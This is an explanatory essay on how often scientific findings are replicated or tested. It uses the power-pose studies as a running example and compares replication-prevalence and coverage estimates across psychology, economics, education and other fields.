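# How Much Published Research Is Ever Replicated, Tested or Built Upon

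## What counts as checking a published finding?

Science corrects itself when later researchers remove errors from accepted results by repeating, using and testing what others have published. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) describes rerunning another researcher's analysis and repeating a study as activities that help with this. The biostatistician John Ioannidis warned in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) that correction does not happen by default. Anyone who accepts a published result on trust, whether a person or an AI system produced it, relies on somebody checking it and on the check being able to reveal a mistake. Below, a finding means a single claim that a paper supports with data or argument, and one paper may contain several.

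One small behavioural experiment is a useful example because other researchers have checked it in almost every way there is. In 2010 the psychologists Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap published a study, with 42 participants, of "power poses", expansive postures such as standing with the hands on the hips. According to Cuddy's website, people who held expansive postures for one minute each felt more powerful, had more testosterone and less cortisol (a stress hormone), and took more risks in a gambling task.

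### Peer review before publication

A journal that receives a paper usually asks a few specialists to read it and advise on whether to publish, a process called peer review. Reviewers can notice a missing control group or a claim that goes beyond the evidence. They do not normally collect new data, and often they could not rerun the analysis because they do not have the original data. Nobody could have told from the 2010 manuscript whether another 42 people would respond to the poses in the same way.

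Reviewers can overlook even the choice of analysis. In *Revisiting the Power Pose Effect*, Credé and Phillips (2017) reanalyzed the original data and found that the hormone results depended heavily on decisions such as which control variables to include. They encouraged editors and reviewers to require authors to examine alternative analyses openly.

Reviewers also take the data on trust. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, recall an eminent Dutch researcher who confessed in 2011 to making up data and experiments. His own students exposed him, not peer review or any attempt at replication. Editors sometimes have checks removed from papers. According to Amy Cuddy's website, the power-pose team originally had a separate study of feelings of power, which they dropped because the editor thought it "just another replication".

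### From reading to a recorded test

After publication, a finding may pass through five stages: people read it, cite it, use it (meaning their own work relies on it), test it, and record the test result where later readers can find it.

Fewer findings generally reach each successive stage between publication and a recorded test. Researchers read more papers than they cite, and a citation is weak evidence of use because an author can mention a paper without relying on it. Researchers who rely on a result often do not check it, and those who check it often do not report what they find. Findings can skip stages, since people cite papers they have not read, and a replication team can pick a finding that nobody has built on.

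Each stage also needs its own measure. Reading leaves indirect traces, such as downloads. Citations are easy to count, though the count depends on the database. To measure use, someone has to read the citing papers and judge what role the earlier finding plays in them. Tests are surprisingly hard to find. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging*, published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, showed that database searches for words such as "replication" miss most of the studies that their own authors identify as replications, because the databases hold few details about each article. Authors also often repeat a procedure without calling it a replication.

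Outcomes are recorded even less consistently. In *Self-correction in science*, the sociologists Peterson and Panofsky (2021) interviewed 60 members of the board of reviewing editors at *Science* about how their fields handle replication, and they distinguish two kinds of correction. In "formal" correction, a failed test leads to an amendment or a retraction of the original paper. In "organic" correction, researchers who cannot get a result to work tell their colleagues and move on, so the finding fades without anyone declaring it wrong. An immunologist on the board said that the community simply forgets such findings. Word of mouth may serve people inside the network well enough, but a newcomer or a reader from another field sees nothing amiss in the paper. Peterson and Panofsky doubt that such private communication suits a science that is increasingly fragmented and global.

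Power posing is an in-between case. Quartz reports that after other researchers failed to replicate the results, Carney posted a letter on her website in 2016 saying she no longer believed in the effect. The letter is public but not part of the article, so someone who downloads the article may not see it. The Association for Psychological Science has described a proposal to make such information easier to find, using databases of replications and software that checks a bibliography against them, as existing tools do for retracted papers.

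### Four ways to check

"Testing" a finding can mean any of four activities, which differ in whether the checker gathers new data and whether they keep the original method.

| Check | Data | Method | Applied to the power-pose experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational reproduction | Original | Original analysis | Rerun the authors' statistics on the 42 participants and see whether the published numbers come out |
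| Robustness check | Original | Other reasonable analyses | Re-analyse the same 42 participants with, say, different control variables and see whether the conclusion holds |
| Direct replication | New | Original method | Recruit new people, put them in the same poses and take the same measurements |
| Conceptual replication | New | A different method or setting | Test whether posture affects people using another outcome, another design or another population |

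Computational reproduction is the least demanding check of a finding, and it can fail in two ways. In their review *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) distinguish an outcome failure, where the rerun gives a different number, from a process failure, where nobody can do the rerun because the data or code are missing. An outcome failure suggests that the published number may be wrong, while a process failure only leaves it unverified.

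The re-analysis by Credé and Phillips was a robustness check. They used a "multiverse analysis", in which the analyst lists the defensible choices at each step, runs the analysis with different combinations of them and looks at how much the result changes. If it changes a lot, the published conclusion depended partly on which choices the authors happened to make, though it may still be true.

Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) carried out a direct replication of a power posing study with a large sample of men and women, and found no effect on hormones or risk tolerance. Even a direct replication differs from the original in its participants, room and year. Nosek and colleagues argue that calling a study a replication is a theoretical commitment, because the researcher must believe that the remaining differences do not matter. Whether they matter can be hard to settle. *Investigating the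 replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large replication project, gives the example of a 2009 American experiment that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama the original claim needed.

Crandall and Sherman (2016) define a conceptual replication as a study that tests the same underlying idea as the original, though its measures, design and participants may all differ substantially. One example is a study by Cuddy and others of whether posing beforehand improves job-interview performance. Simone Schnall, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, has argued that the press is wrong to say psychologists almost never replicate, because most papers in her field approach one question by several methods and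 routinely build on other people's work. *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?* examines a stronger version of this argument, that conceptual replications are common and test a claim better than direct ones do.

A failed conceptual replication may not count against the original finding. If posing did nothing for job interviews, a believer could reasonably conclude that the effect does not extend to interviews and keep full confidence in the 2010 result. Nosek and colleagues therefore propose calling a study a replication only if every possible outcome would change one's confidence in the original finding. If a success would raise confidence but a failure would only show a limit on where the effect applies, the study tests how far the finding generalises. For this reason they consider the direct/conceptual distinction counterproductive, though they acknowledge that others defend it. The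 two labels are still useful for describing what a researcher did, but the rule is better for judging whether a conceptual replication could have counted against the original claim.

Other sources use these words differently. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation's own "reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. In economics, one influential scheme uses "reproduction" to mean drawing a fresh sample, and another uses "pure replication" to mean rerunning the original analysis.

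A finding can pass every check and still be false. For example, people who stand with their hands on their hips might guess what the experimenter hopes to see and report feeling powerful to oblige. Recalculating the numbers, re-analysing the data and repeating the experiment with new participants would then all support the original finding, even though posture had no effect. A failed replication isn't final either, since the second study may be the faulty one. Power posing is still in dispute. Researchers writing in Medical Xpress (2022) combined dozens of studies and concluded that the idea has some merit, although earlier research had overhyped it.

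### Three numbers called the replication rate

Suppose a field published 2,000 papers, each with one finding, and then another 1,000. Ten of the newer papers are replications. Seven retest the same famous experiment from the older set, and the other three each retest one older paper. Five of the ten get the original result.

Any of three figures could be reported as the field's "replication rate." Replication prevalence is the share of published papers that are themselves replication studies, which is ten in 1,000 among the newer papers, or 1%. Coverage is the share of published findings that have ever been the target of a test, which is four in 2,000 among the older ones, or 0.2%. The replication success rate is the share of attempted replications that obtain the original result, which is five in ten, or 50%.

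Studies of replication measure different things. In *Do Economists Replicate?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) compared three reviews of economics and found that two measured how many published papers are replicated, while the third measured how many are replications. This largely explains why the reviews' results were so far apart. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* uses "replication rates" to mean how often replication attempts succeed.

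Confusing prevalence, coverage and success rate leads to bad inferences. The 50% success rate in the invented field comes from ten attempts to replicate four findings. It would be a fair guess for the 1,996 untested findings only if the replicators had picked their targets more or less at random, and the fact that seven teams chose the same famous experiment suggests that they did not. If an eighth team retested that experiment, prevalence would rise but coverage would not change. A field in which nobody replicates anything has no success rate, which outsiders can mistake for having no failures.

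All three numbers also depend on what counts as a test. One of the reviews that Ankel-Peters and colleagues examined counted a study of how Indian farmers learn from each other about a water-saving technology as a replication of a study of how Ghanaian pineapple growers learn about fertiliser. That is defensible if any related evidence counts, but Ankel-Peters and colleagues prefer to count "policing replications", which directly challenge an earlier paper and name it in the title or abstract. The success rate also depends on whether success means a statistically significant result in the same direction, an effect of similar size, or something else.

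### When use exposes an error

If the scientists Peterson and Panofsky interviewed are right, most checking happens outside studies labelled as replications. Few of these scientists would repeat an experiment just to see whether it was correct, but they do repeat all or part of one when they want to build on it. Peterson and Panofsky call this motive "integrative", and they call the motive of finding out whether a claim is true "diagnostic". Downstream use, meaning any later work that relies on a finding, might therefore involve a good deal of testing that counts of replications miss.

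Whether using a finding also checks it depends on how the later work would turn out if the finding were false. Earp and Trafimow recommend treating a failed replication as Bayesian evidence, which shifts confidence by some amount, and the same approach works for research that uses a finding. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that power poses lower cortisol, and consider three projects that rely on the claim. The probabilities are made up.

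- A stress treatment consists of nothing but posing, and the team measures cortisol. It works 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A failure cuts the researcher's confidence from 50% to about 17%.
- A public-speaking course includes posing along with weeks of rehearsal, and the organisers ask whether students feel calmer. It works 80% of the time if the claim is true and 70% if it is false, because rehearsal helps anyway. A failure brings confidence down only to 40%, and a success lifts it only to about 53%.
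- A laboratory tries to trace the effect with a very delicate technique. It works 30% of the time if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. A failure leaves confidence at about 42%, since failure was likely either way, although a success would raise it to about 86%.

The speaking course could run for years on a false claim without any visible problem. A false claim would cause problems in the delicate experiment, but the laboratory would have good reason to blame its own work. Only the first project's failure would give its users much evidence about the claim.

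A laboratory that wants to use a result has a strong incentive to make it work, so it may substitute a reagent, skip the parts it does not need and adjust the rest. Success then shows that some version of the procedure is useful, but not that the published claim is right. Selective reporting can also make a line of work look successful. After a replication of power posing failed, the original researchers reviewed 33 successful studies of expansive posture, looking for differences in procedure that might explain the failure. Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) objected that the first question was whether those studies were evidence of an effect at all, since successful studies are more likely to be published.

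The reverse problem, in which a failed check is blamed on something other than the finding, comes up repeatedly in Peterson and Panofsky's interviews. A cell biologist spent about a year trying to film one living cell for about an hour, stain a slide that held thousands of cells, and then find the same cell again. Anyone who failed at that would suspect their own technique. An endocrinologist said his laboratory might try a promising result six or seven times, drop it, and still not be willing to call it wrong. A medical researcher who kept losing out to a prolific rival as a postdoc concluded that he himself was incompetent, but the rival had been falsifying data.

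Peterson and Panofsky attribute the difference between fields to "task uncertainty", the degree to which the relevant variables are unknown and the techniques unstandardised. Where task uncertainty is low, using a finding tests it well. A condensed-matter physicist told them that when one group reports something, another should have it within six months, and that if people cannot reproduce an interesting result they discard it. A physicist said of Jan Hendrik Schön, who fabricated data in a series of papers in the early 2000s, that he could not have escaped with the whole world trying to reproduce his work. These are senior scientists' views of their own fields, which may be flattering, and Peterson and Panofsky present them as views. But biologists volunteered many accounts of ambiguous failure, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to look good.

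Even a clear failure to replicate a finding can be hard to get into the published record. A parasitologist on the board told Peterson and Panofsky about a paper that made no biological sense to him and bore directly on his own research. His team repeated the work as exactly as they could, and the finding did not replicate. Publishing that result took two years, and the journal neither retracted nor corrected the original article. He said he probably would not do it that way again.

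## How often do replication studies appear in the literature?

Estimates of how common replication studies are depend on how researchers find them, usually by searching a database for a word or reading a random sample of articles, and on what they count as a replication. For psychology alone, these choices move the estimate from 0.2% to nearly 20%.

### Psychology by keyword

The most commonly quoted figure is about 1%. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched the complete publication history since 1900 of the 100 psychology journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. Roughly 1.6% of the publications used the term "replication". A paper can use the word without replicating anything, for instance to call for future replications, so they read a random sample of 500 of these articles. Only 68% were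 actual replications, which brought the overall rate down to 1.07%.

Only 14% of those were direct replications, according to Nature's *Psychologists do some soul searching*, a blog post about the paper. That would make direct replications about 0.15% of everything the journals published.

A different team later counted only direct replications and got almost the same result. *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology*, the abstract of a conference talk, reports that 169 of 84,834 empirical articles (0.2%) published between 2010 and 2021 in the 100 highest-impact psychology journals were direct replications, or about 14 a year. Of the 88 journals in the final sample, 54 published none, and the other 34 published about five each over the period.

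The team found candidates by keyword and then checked them by hand. According to Katherine Corker, who reviewed the study for a journal in 2024 and later posted her report on the manuscript review site PREreview, an article counted only if a direct replication of an earlier paper was one of its main points. The team used a separate code for direct replications in papers that were mainly about something else, and left them out of the total. It also excluded replications within a single article, where a second experiment repeats the first. Corker thought the 0.2% "likely very conservative" and worried that a casual reader would assume it covered the papers in the separate category. Her concern is reasonable, because a common kind of psychology paper opens by repeating a published effect in one experiment and then extends it, and this definition excludes the opening experiment.

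### Psychology by reading

A keyword search misses replications that don't use the keyword in the text searched. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*, avoided this problem by reading a random sample of articles. They drew 250 from the 224,556 psychology articles and reviews in the Scopus database, which covered 1,323 journals instead of only the top 100. After they excluded articles they could not obtain, articles not in English and articles without data, 188 remained. Ten of these, or 5% (95% confidence interval 3% to 8%), claimed to include a replication.

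Ten articles is a small basis for an estimate, but if the true rate in this population had been 1.07%, the sample should have contained about two. Some of the difference may be real, because these articles appeared between 2014 and 2017, after psychologists had begun to worry publicly about replication, and because less prestigious journals may publish more replications. But Hardwicke and colleagues also used a different measure, counting any article that claimed to report a replication, even if the replication was only one of several studies in it.

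*Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the 1% figure. Two of its four studies were preregistered replications of the 2012 work, meaning that the author fixed the plan before collecting the data. They sampled psychology articles without first searching a database, and nearly 20% of 1,224 articles identified some replication. The articles were from before 2012, so newer habits in the field cannot explain the result.

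An article could count toward that 20% if it used "replication" or a variant of the word to state an aim of the study, to report that the researchers had duplicated a method, or to describe re-examining a finding from prior studies. So a paper on a new question could qualify because its authors wrote that their procedure replicated an earlier experiment's. As the abstract words them, the criteria don't require replication to be the paper's main purpose, or the earlier study to be by different researchers. Including articles that repeat a procedure without using the word would raise the figure further.

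This kind of partial repetition is probably common. Rubin's *Critical Metascience Roundup* describes interviews by Sven Ulpts in which researchers said that exact replication was not worth the effort, but that they did build parts of previous studies into their own. They called these "partial replications". *Negativland*, an earlier article on psychology's unpublished results, similarly argues that more replications exist than people believe, because researchers tend to notice only the exact ones.

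Most psychologists might not accept such work as replication. In *Australian and Italian Psychologists’ View of Replication*, Agnoli, Fraser and colleagues (2021) gave academic psychologists ten descriptions of a study and asked which ones counted. Nearly everyone (98% of the Australians and 96% of the Italians) chose redoing an experiment with everything the same, redoing it with only the population changed, or both. On average, descriptions that involved changing the method were chosen by only 14% of the Australians and 8% of the Italians. A paper that re-examines an old finding with a new method would be in the 20%, but most of these psychologists would not call it a replication.

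The same survey asked what percentage of published psychology studies are replications. The median guess was 13% among the Australians and 20% among the Italians. Agnoli and colleagues had told them to think only of studies that kept the same population, methods and statistical analyses. For replications of that sort, their guesses were far too high on any of the counts above, so the 2026 result does not support them.

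### How much of the gap comes from the search, and how much from the definition

*Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* estimates that database searches miss over 80% of author-identified replications. If the 2012 search missed replications at that rate, its figure of 1.07% should have been at least 5%, which is about what Hardwicke and colleagues found by reading papers. The remaining difference, between 5% and nearly 20%, would then come mostly from what each team counted as a replication.

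This reconstruction is rough because the miss rate applies to a broad class of articles, including those that mention a replicated procedure only once, in the methods section. These are the hardest to find and to recognise as tests. A paper devoted to replicating another is more likely to say so in its title or abstract, where a database search will find it, so the 1.07% probably needs less than a fivefold correction. The correction may be smaller still for papers wholly devoted to direct replication, like the 169.

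Replication studies are not always labelled as replications, even where one would expect it. *Comparative clinical trials in psychotherapy* examined whether trials with large effects had later replications. The researchers collected every paper that cited each trial, presuming that a replication would use the word in its title or abstract. Only one citing paper did, so two raters judged each citing paper against a list of criteria instead. The label is also sometimes missing in usable security, the study of how people cope with security tools, although the field's main conference, SOUPS, has asked authors in its call for papers to put "replication" in the title. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) lists 11 replications from that conference, eight of which have the word in the title.

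The 2026 re-estimate also collected earlier estimates for behavioural research in general, which ranged from 1% to 76%. It attributes the spread to factors such as the discipline, the terminology, and which sections of an article researchers read. A "replication rate" reported without these details is close to meaningless.

### Economics

Figures in economics vary even more widely, from 0.1% to 60%. The lowest comes from *Replication Studies in Economics*, by Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues (2018), who ranked all 126,505 articles that the top 50 economics journals published between 1974 and 2014 by how likely they were to be replications. They based the ranking on how often each article's title and abstract used words such as "revisit", "comment" and "reappraisal", or referred to another article. They then read the 100 highest-ranked articles in each journal and added cases from an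 existing database, the ReplicationWiki. In total, they found 130 replications, or 0.1%.

An article counted as a replication only if its main purpose was to test an earlier publication. Articles that reproduced a known result to check the data before doing something new with them did not count. Mueller-Langer and colleagues also required that both the replication and its target appeared in the top 50 journals. This restriction seems to have excluded few replications, since they report that an earlier search that also covered the 283 lower-ranked economics journals in the Web of Science database found only 162.

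Ankel-Peters and colleagues counted policing replications, those that openly challenge a named paper, in the top 50 journals from 2010 to 2020. They found 259 among 29,682 papers, or 0.9%. This is about nine times the older figure, but it is hard to say how much of the increase is real, because the two counts cover mostly different years and a paper can prominently challenge an earlier one without that being its main purpose.

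The 60% is a measure of coverage, not prevalence. It comes from a 2017 review by Berry and others of the 70 papers in one 2010 volume of the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. The reviewers read every paper that cited any of the 70. Ankel-Peters and colleagues set out what happens when the definition tightens while the papers stay the same:

- 60% of the 70 papers had at least one later paper that replicated, extended or stress-tested them, in a broad sense of those words.
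- 28.6% had a later paper with results that spoke directly to whether the main hypothesis was true.
- Two papers, or about 3%, had a replication that used the original analysis on a fresh sample from the same population.
- None had a later paper that reran the original analysis on the original data.

The search method cannot be the explanation here, because the reviewers read the same citing papers throughout. But the measured rate also depends on where reviewers look for replications. Sukhtankar's review of development economics, also from 2017, found that 3.3% of papers had a replication in a peer-reviewed journal, and 6.2% had one when it also counted working papers, which economists circulate before or instead of journal publication.

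### Other fields

Two of the psychology counts can be compared fairly with similar counts in other fields. Makel and Plucker, two of the researchers behind the 1.07%, searched the complete publication history of the top 100 education journals. *Study details shortage of replication in education research* (2014), a news report, gives their replication rate as 0.13%, about an eighth of the psychology rate. For the social sciences, *An empirical assessment of transparency and reproducibility-related research practices* used the same design as Hardwicke and colleagues, a random sample of 250 articles from 2014 to 2017. Two of the 156 articles with data (1%) reported a replication, compared with 5% in psychology.

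*Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* also supports this pattern. It gathered 177 replication studies and re-analyses from 2018 and 2019, of which 86 came from psychology, only six from biomedicine, and five each from economics and education. These are counts of replications, not shares of all papers, so they don't directly measure prevalence. But biomedicine publishes far more than psychology does, and psychology, the field best known for its replication crisis, seems to replicate more than neighbouring fields.

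Counts in narrower fields are mostly low, with one exception:

- In marketing, Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2007 study that put the rate at 1.2%.
- In ecology and evolution, the author of *Rate and success of study replication in ecology and evolution* searched the full text of 38,730 papers. Eleven claimed to have replicated a published study, and nine of those really had, which is 0.023%, or one paper in about 4,300.
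- In biomedicine, the researchers behind *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models of Opioid Addiction?* coded 255 papers from 2019 to 2023 and found no replications. They compare this with 0.4% in a sample of 244 addiction medicine papers, which is a single paper, and none in 100 papers on smoking.
- In computing education, *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) reports 63 replications among 2,516 papers from 2019 to 2025, or 2.5%.

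The ecology figure shows that searching the full text doesn't guarantee a high count. Ecologists often repeat a study in a different species, and *Rate and success of study replication in ecology and evolution* follows an older paper in calling this "quasireplication". It reserves "true replication" for tests of the same hypothesis in the same species. Under the broad criteria of the 2026 psychology paper, many quasireplications would presumably count as replications, and the rate in ecology would be much higher.

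The biomedical samples are too small to show whether replications are absent or as common as in marketing, because finding none in 255 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. Strict coding does not explain the zero count, because the coders counted a practice as present when in doubt. All three samples also concern addiction, which is a small part of biomedicine.

Counts of replications usually include those done by the original researchers. In education these are 48.2% of all replications, so independent replications make up roughly 0.07% of published articles. Eight of the 24 usable-security replications had an author from the original team, compared with only 9% of the collection of 177 studies from several disciplines. A team that repeats its own work can detect a chance result, but it is likely to make the same procedural mistakes again, and it has an interest in the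 outcome. In education, replications by entirely new teams succeeded less often than those by the original authors.

### Which figure answers which question

| Question | Estimate | Who counted | How they found replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is a direct replication a main point of an article in a leading psychology journal? | 0.2% (2010–2021) | *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology* | Keyword search, then checking by hand |
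| How often does such an article both use the word where a search finds it and report a replication? | 1.07% (since 1900) | *Replications in Psychology Research* | Keyword search, then reading 500 articles |
| How often does a psychology article claim to include a replication? | 5% (2014–2017) | Hardwicke and colleagues | Reading a random sample |
| How often do psychologists say that they repeated an earlier method or re-examined an earlier finding? | Nearly 20% (before 2012) | *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* | Reading a sample drawn without a search |
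| How often is testing an earlier paper the main purpose of an article in a leading economics journal? | 0.1% (1974–2014) | Mueller-Langer and colleagues | Keywords in titles and abstracts, then reading the likeliest articles |
| How often does such an article openly challenge a named earlier paper? | 0.9% (2010–2020) | Ankel-Peters and colleagues | Review of the top 50 journals |

The figures below 1% are estimates of how much of the literature consists of deliberate tests of earlier work that later readers can find and recognise as such. The 20% figure is a better guide, at least for psychology, to how often researchers repeat something from an earlier study in the course of their work. It supports the view of the scientists Peterson and Panofsky interviewed, that most repetition happens inside new research.

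But the 20% is weak evidence about how often anyone could have discovered an error. Some of those articles will have repeated a finding closely enough that a failure would have counted against it. Others borrowed a questionnaire or a procedure, and the new study could have gone well whether or not the original claim was true, as with the public-speaking course that included power posing. The abstract gives no breakdown. The share of psychology articles that could have exposed a mistake in an earlier one is probably between 0.2% and 20%, but I wouldn't rely on any particular value in that range.

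### Have time and journal policies raised the numbers?

Replications have become more common over time in some fields. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty found that psychologists had published them at a higher rate in recent decades, and the number of direct replications in psychology rose slightly between 2010 and 2021. In education, the share of studies that were replications rose from one in 2,000 in 1990 to about one in 500 by 2014.

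In other fields there has been little change, or a decline. In computing education, the share of replications was 2.38% for 2009 to 2018 and 2.50% for 2019 to 2025. The later period produced 63 replications, when about 60 would have been expected at the earlier rate. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* also reports that more of the authors were replicating their own work. In economics, Ankel-Peters and colleagues studied comments in the *American Economic Review*, which are short articles that challenge papers the journal has published. The share of comments has fallen for decades and is now under 3%, even though the journal publishes many more empirical papers than it used to.

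Keyword counts measure such trends poorly. If journals start to ask for the word "replication" in titles, as SOUPS does, or if authors come to see the label as an advantage, searches will find more replications each year even if researchers aren't doing more of them. This is hard to rule out for the small rises above.

About 30% of the psychology journals in the 2010–2021 count had a stated policy of considering replications, and *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology* reports that these were about eight times more likely to publish them. A journal's impact factor made no difference. If the journals were of similar size, the eightfold gap and the overall rate of 0.2% imply that direct replications made up around 0.5% of articles in journals with a policy and less than 0.1% in the rest. So even if the policies caused the whole difference and every journal adopted one, only about one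 article in 200 would be a direct replication.

The policies may not have caused it, because editors who already like replications are the most likely to write a policy welcoming them. In her review, Corker also pointed out that the researchers took the policies from a database that is updated only sporadically, and that editors add and drop policies when a new team takes over. One cannot tell from such data whether the policy came before the replications.

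Editors' willingness to publish replications is not enough to make them common. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed the editors of the top 50 economics journals, 79% of those who replied said they published replications of their own journal's papers, yet policing replications were 0.9% of what the journals printed. Mueller-Langer and colleagues recount an older economic argument that may explain some of this. Replications attract fewer citations than original work, so researchers have little reason to write them. The editor of a prestigious journal can also expect a lower-ranked one to publish a replication of the prestigious journal's paper, which brings the original extra citations without taking up the prestigious journal's space. Mueller-Langer and colleagues also found signs that replication is more common where journals require authors to disclose their data, which makes checking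 easier.

Most of the psychologists whom Agnoli and colleagues surveyed said that they or their students sometimes or often replicated studies, but most had published no replication in the previous five years. The obstacle they named most often was the difficulty of getting a replication published. All the counts in this section therefore miss an unknown number of unpublished replications, and failures are probably overrepresented among them. *Negativland* cites a survey of researchers who study the outcomes of psychological therapy, in which 82% submitted their paper when the clients had improved and 43% when they had not.

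Some journals now help organise checks of their articles instead of waiting for researchers to submit them. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes one such project, run by the journal *Psychological Science* with the Institute for Replication, a network that organises checks of published research. Independent teams tried to reproduce 64 of the 146 eligible articles (44%) that the journal published in 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of this work is computational reproduction, and none of it is counted in estimates of how common replication is, whatever the search method, because the teams wrote reports rather than journal articles.

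## What share of findings is ever tested, and which ones are chosen?

To get from a count of replication papers to coverage, the share of published findings that anyone has tested, one also needs to know how often replications share a target. Suppose a field has published 100,000 papers and 0.2% of them are direct replications, the rate in leading psychology journals. That makes 200 replications. If each paper that attracts replicators attracts two replications on average, the 200 have reached only 100 papers, and coverage is 0.1%. In general:

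coverage = prevalence × papers tested per replication article ÷ tests per tested paper

In the example, this is 0.2% × 1 ÷ 2. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| Change to the example | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100,000 papers | 0.1% |
| No two replications share a target | 200 of 100,000 papers | 0.2% |
| Each paper has five findings, and replicators test only one of them | 100 of 500,000 findings | 0.02% |
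| One extra article reports tests of 164 other papers | 264 of 100,000 papers | 0.26% |
| Count one year's papers, and wait for later replications | About 150 of 100,000 papers | 0.15% |
| For each published replication, three more go unpublished, with the same two tests per target | 400 of 100,000 papers | 0.4% |

Counting findings instead of papers lowers the share tested the most. A paper with five findings counts as tested once somebody has retested one of them, but that is little help to a reader who relies on one of the other four.

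Large projects raise coverage while barely affecting prevalence. *Did you know this study was replicated?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler) mentions more than 20 large replication projects. It reports that the replication arm of SCORE, a research programme on the social and behavioural sciences, tested 164 papers. In the example, one article reporting 164 tests would raise prevalence from 0.200% to 0.201% but multiply coverage by 2.6. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) also checked claims from 110 economics and political science papers, mostly by rerunning and re-analysing the original data. As such projects multiply, prevalence becomes a worse guide to coverage.

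The 0.1% describes the whole literature at one moment, including papers too recent for anyone to have retested. In a growing field, the share of one year's papers that eventually get tested is higher, because the later literature that tests them is larger. Mueller-Langer and colleagues, in *The overall incidence of published replication studies in economics is minuscule* (2018), put the doubling time of scientific output at nine years. In their data, replications appeared about five years after the original article, by which time the field would be about 1.5 times as large. The share tested rises by the same factor only if replication keeps up with growth, and in the top 50 economics journals it fell slightly behind.

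Assuming two tests per target may be too pessimistic for some fields. The 130 replications that Mueller-Langer and colleagues found in those economics journals each had a different target, so coverage was the same as prevalence, 0.1%. But only 29 of them applied the original method to new data, so direct replications covered about 0.02% of articles, or one in 4,400.

### Direct measures of coverage

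Another approach is to list the findings that researchers have tested. The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT) keeps a database called FLoRA that links original studies to later replications and reproductions. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* counts a study as a replication only if the researchers state that aim before they report results, name a specific target, and test one of its central claims. These rules exclude most of the partial repetition that happens within new research.

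FORRT's *Browse the FLoRA Replication Atlas* reports 4,406 original findings, but some of these should not count as tested. One of the atlas's lists, *Studies published in the 2020s*, includes papers from 2026 with no replication on record, apparently because they are themselves replications of older work.

Taken at face value, the 4,406 entries would cover only 2% of the 224,556 psychology articles and reviews that Scopus lists for 2014 to 2017, even if they all came from that set. They come from many fields and decades, so the recorded share of the whole literature must be far lower.

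Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026) write in *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* that the replicability of over 95% of psychological research is unknown. Their abstract doesn't explain how they got this figure. It is consistent with the counts above, but if the share tested is close to 0.1% or even 1%, "over 95%" greatly understates how much is untested.

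FORRT calls the database neither representative nor comprehensive. Its size partly reflects how fast volunteers add records. Earlier in 2026, Weinerova and colleagues reported just over 2,100 pairs of original and replication, with another 1,000 awaiting validation. Researchers may not know how many replications exist in their own field either. *Assessing the Rate of Replication in Economics* (Berry, Coffman and colleagues, 2017) surveyed authors about how many replications existed and found substantial uncertainty.

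A looser measure is whether a second paper has reported on the same claim, whatever its purpose. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) used a database of claims that curators had extracted from toxicology papers, for example that a certain chemical lowers the expression (roughly, the activity) of a certain gene. The study covered 51,292 claims that could be compared with a large set of experiments run by robots. Of these, 89% had support from only one paper, 8% from two, and 3% from three or more.

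Some of the claims with one supporting paper also had a paper reporting the opposite effect. Including those, a second paper had addressed between 11% and 17% of the claims. That is at least a hundred times the coverage in the worked example, mainly because a paper didn't have to be a replication to count. The 3,363 articles contributed about 15 claims each, which suggests that many of the claims came from experiments measuring lots of genes at once, which would often have repeated an earlier result without setting out to.

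A by-product can still expose an error, since the second experiment could come out the other way. But pairs of papers that shared an author disagreed about the direction of the effect in only 1.1% of cases, compared with 11.1% for pairs that did not. Part of this difference could be innocent, because one laboratory tends to use the same cells and doses each time. Either way, a second paper from the same group is weaker support than it appears to be.

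### Which papers do replicators choose?

Mueller-Langer and colleagues studied which economics papers get replicated by comparing the 130 replicated articles with the other empirical articles in the same journal issues, 1,243 articles in all. Articles in the same issue share a journal and a publication date, so neither could explain why one was replicated and another was not. The researchers estimated how the chance of replication varied with an article's other characteristics. They counted citations only up to the year before the replication was published, so the replication could not have caused them.

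Articles with more citations were more likely to be replicated. In an earlier version of the study, *The Economics of Replication* (Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues, 2017), replicated articles in the five most prestigious journals had on average 101 citations before the replication, against 25 for their neighbours. In the other journals the averages were 25 and seven. The later estimates imply that, for a typical article, twice as many citations went with a chance of replication about three to five percentage points higher. That increase is for a sample in which 10.5% of articles had a replication, a far higher share than in economics as a whole.

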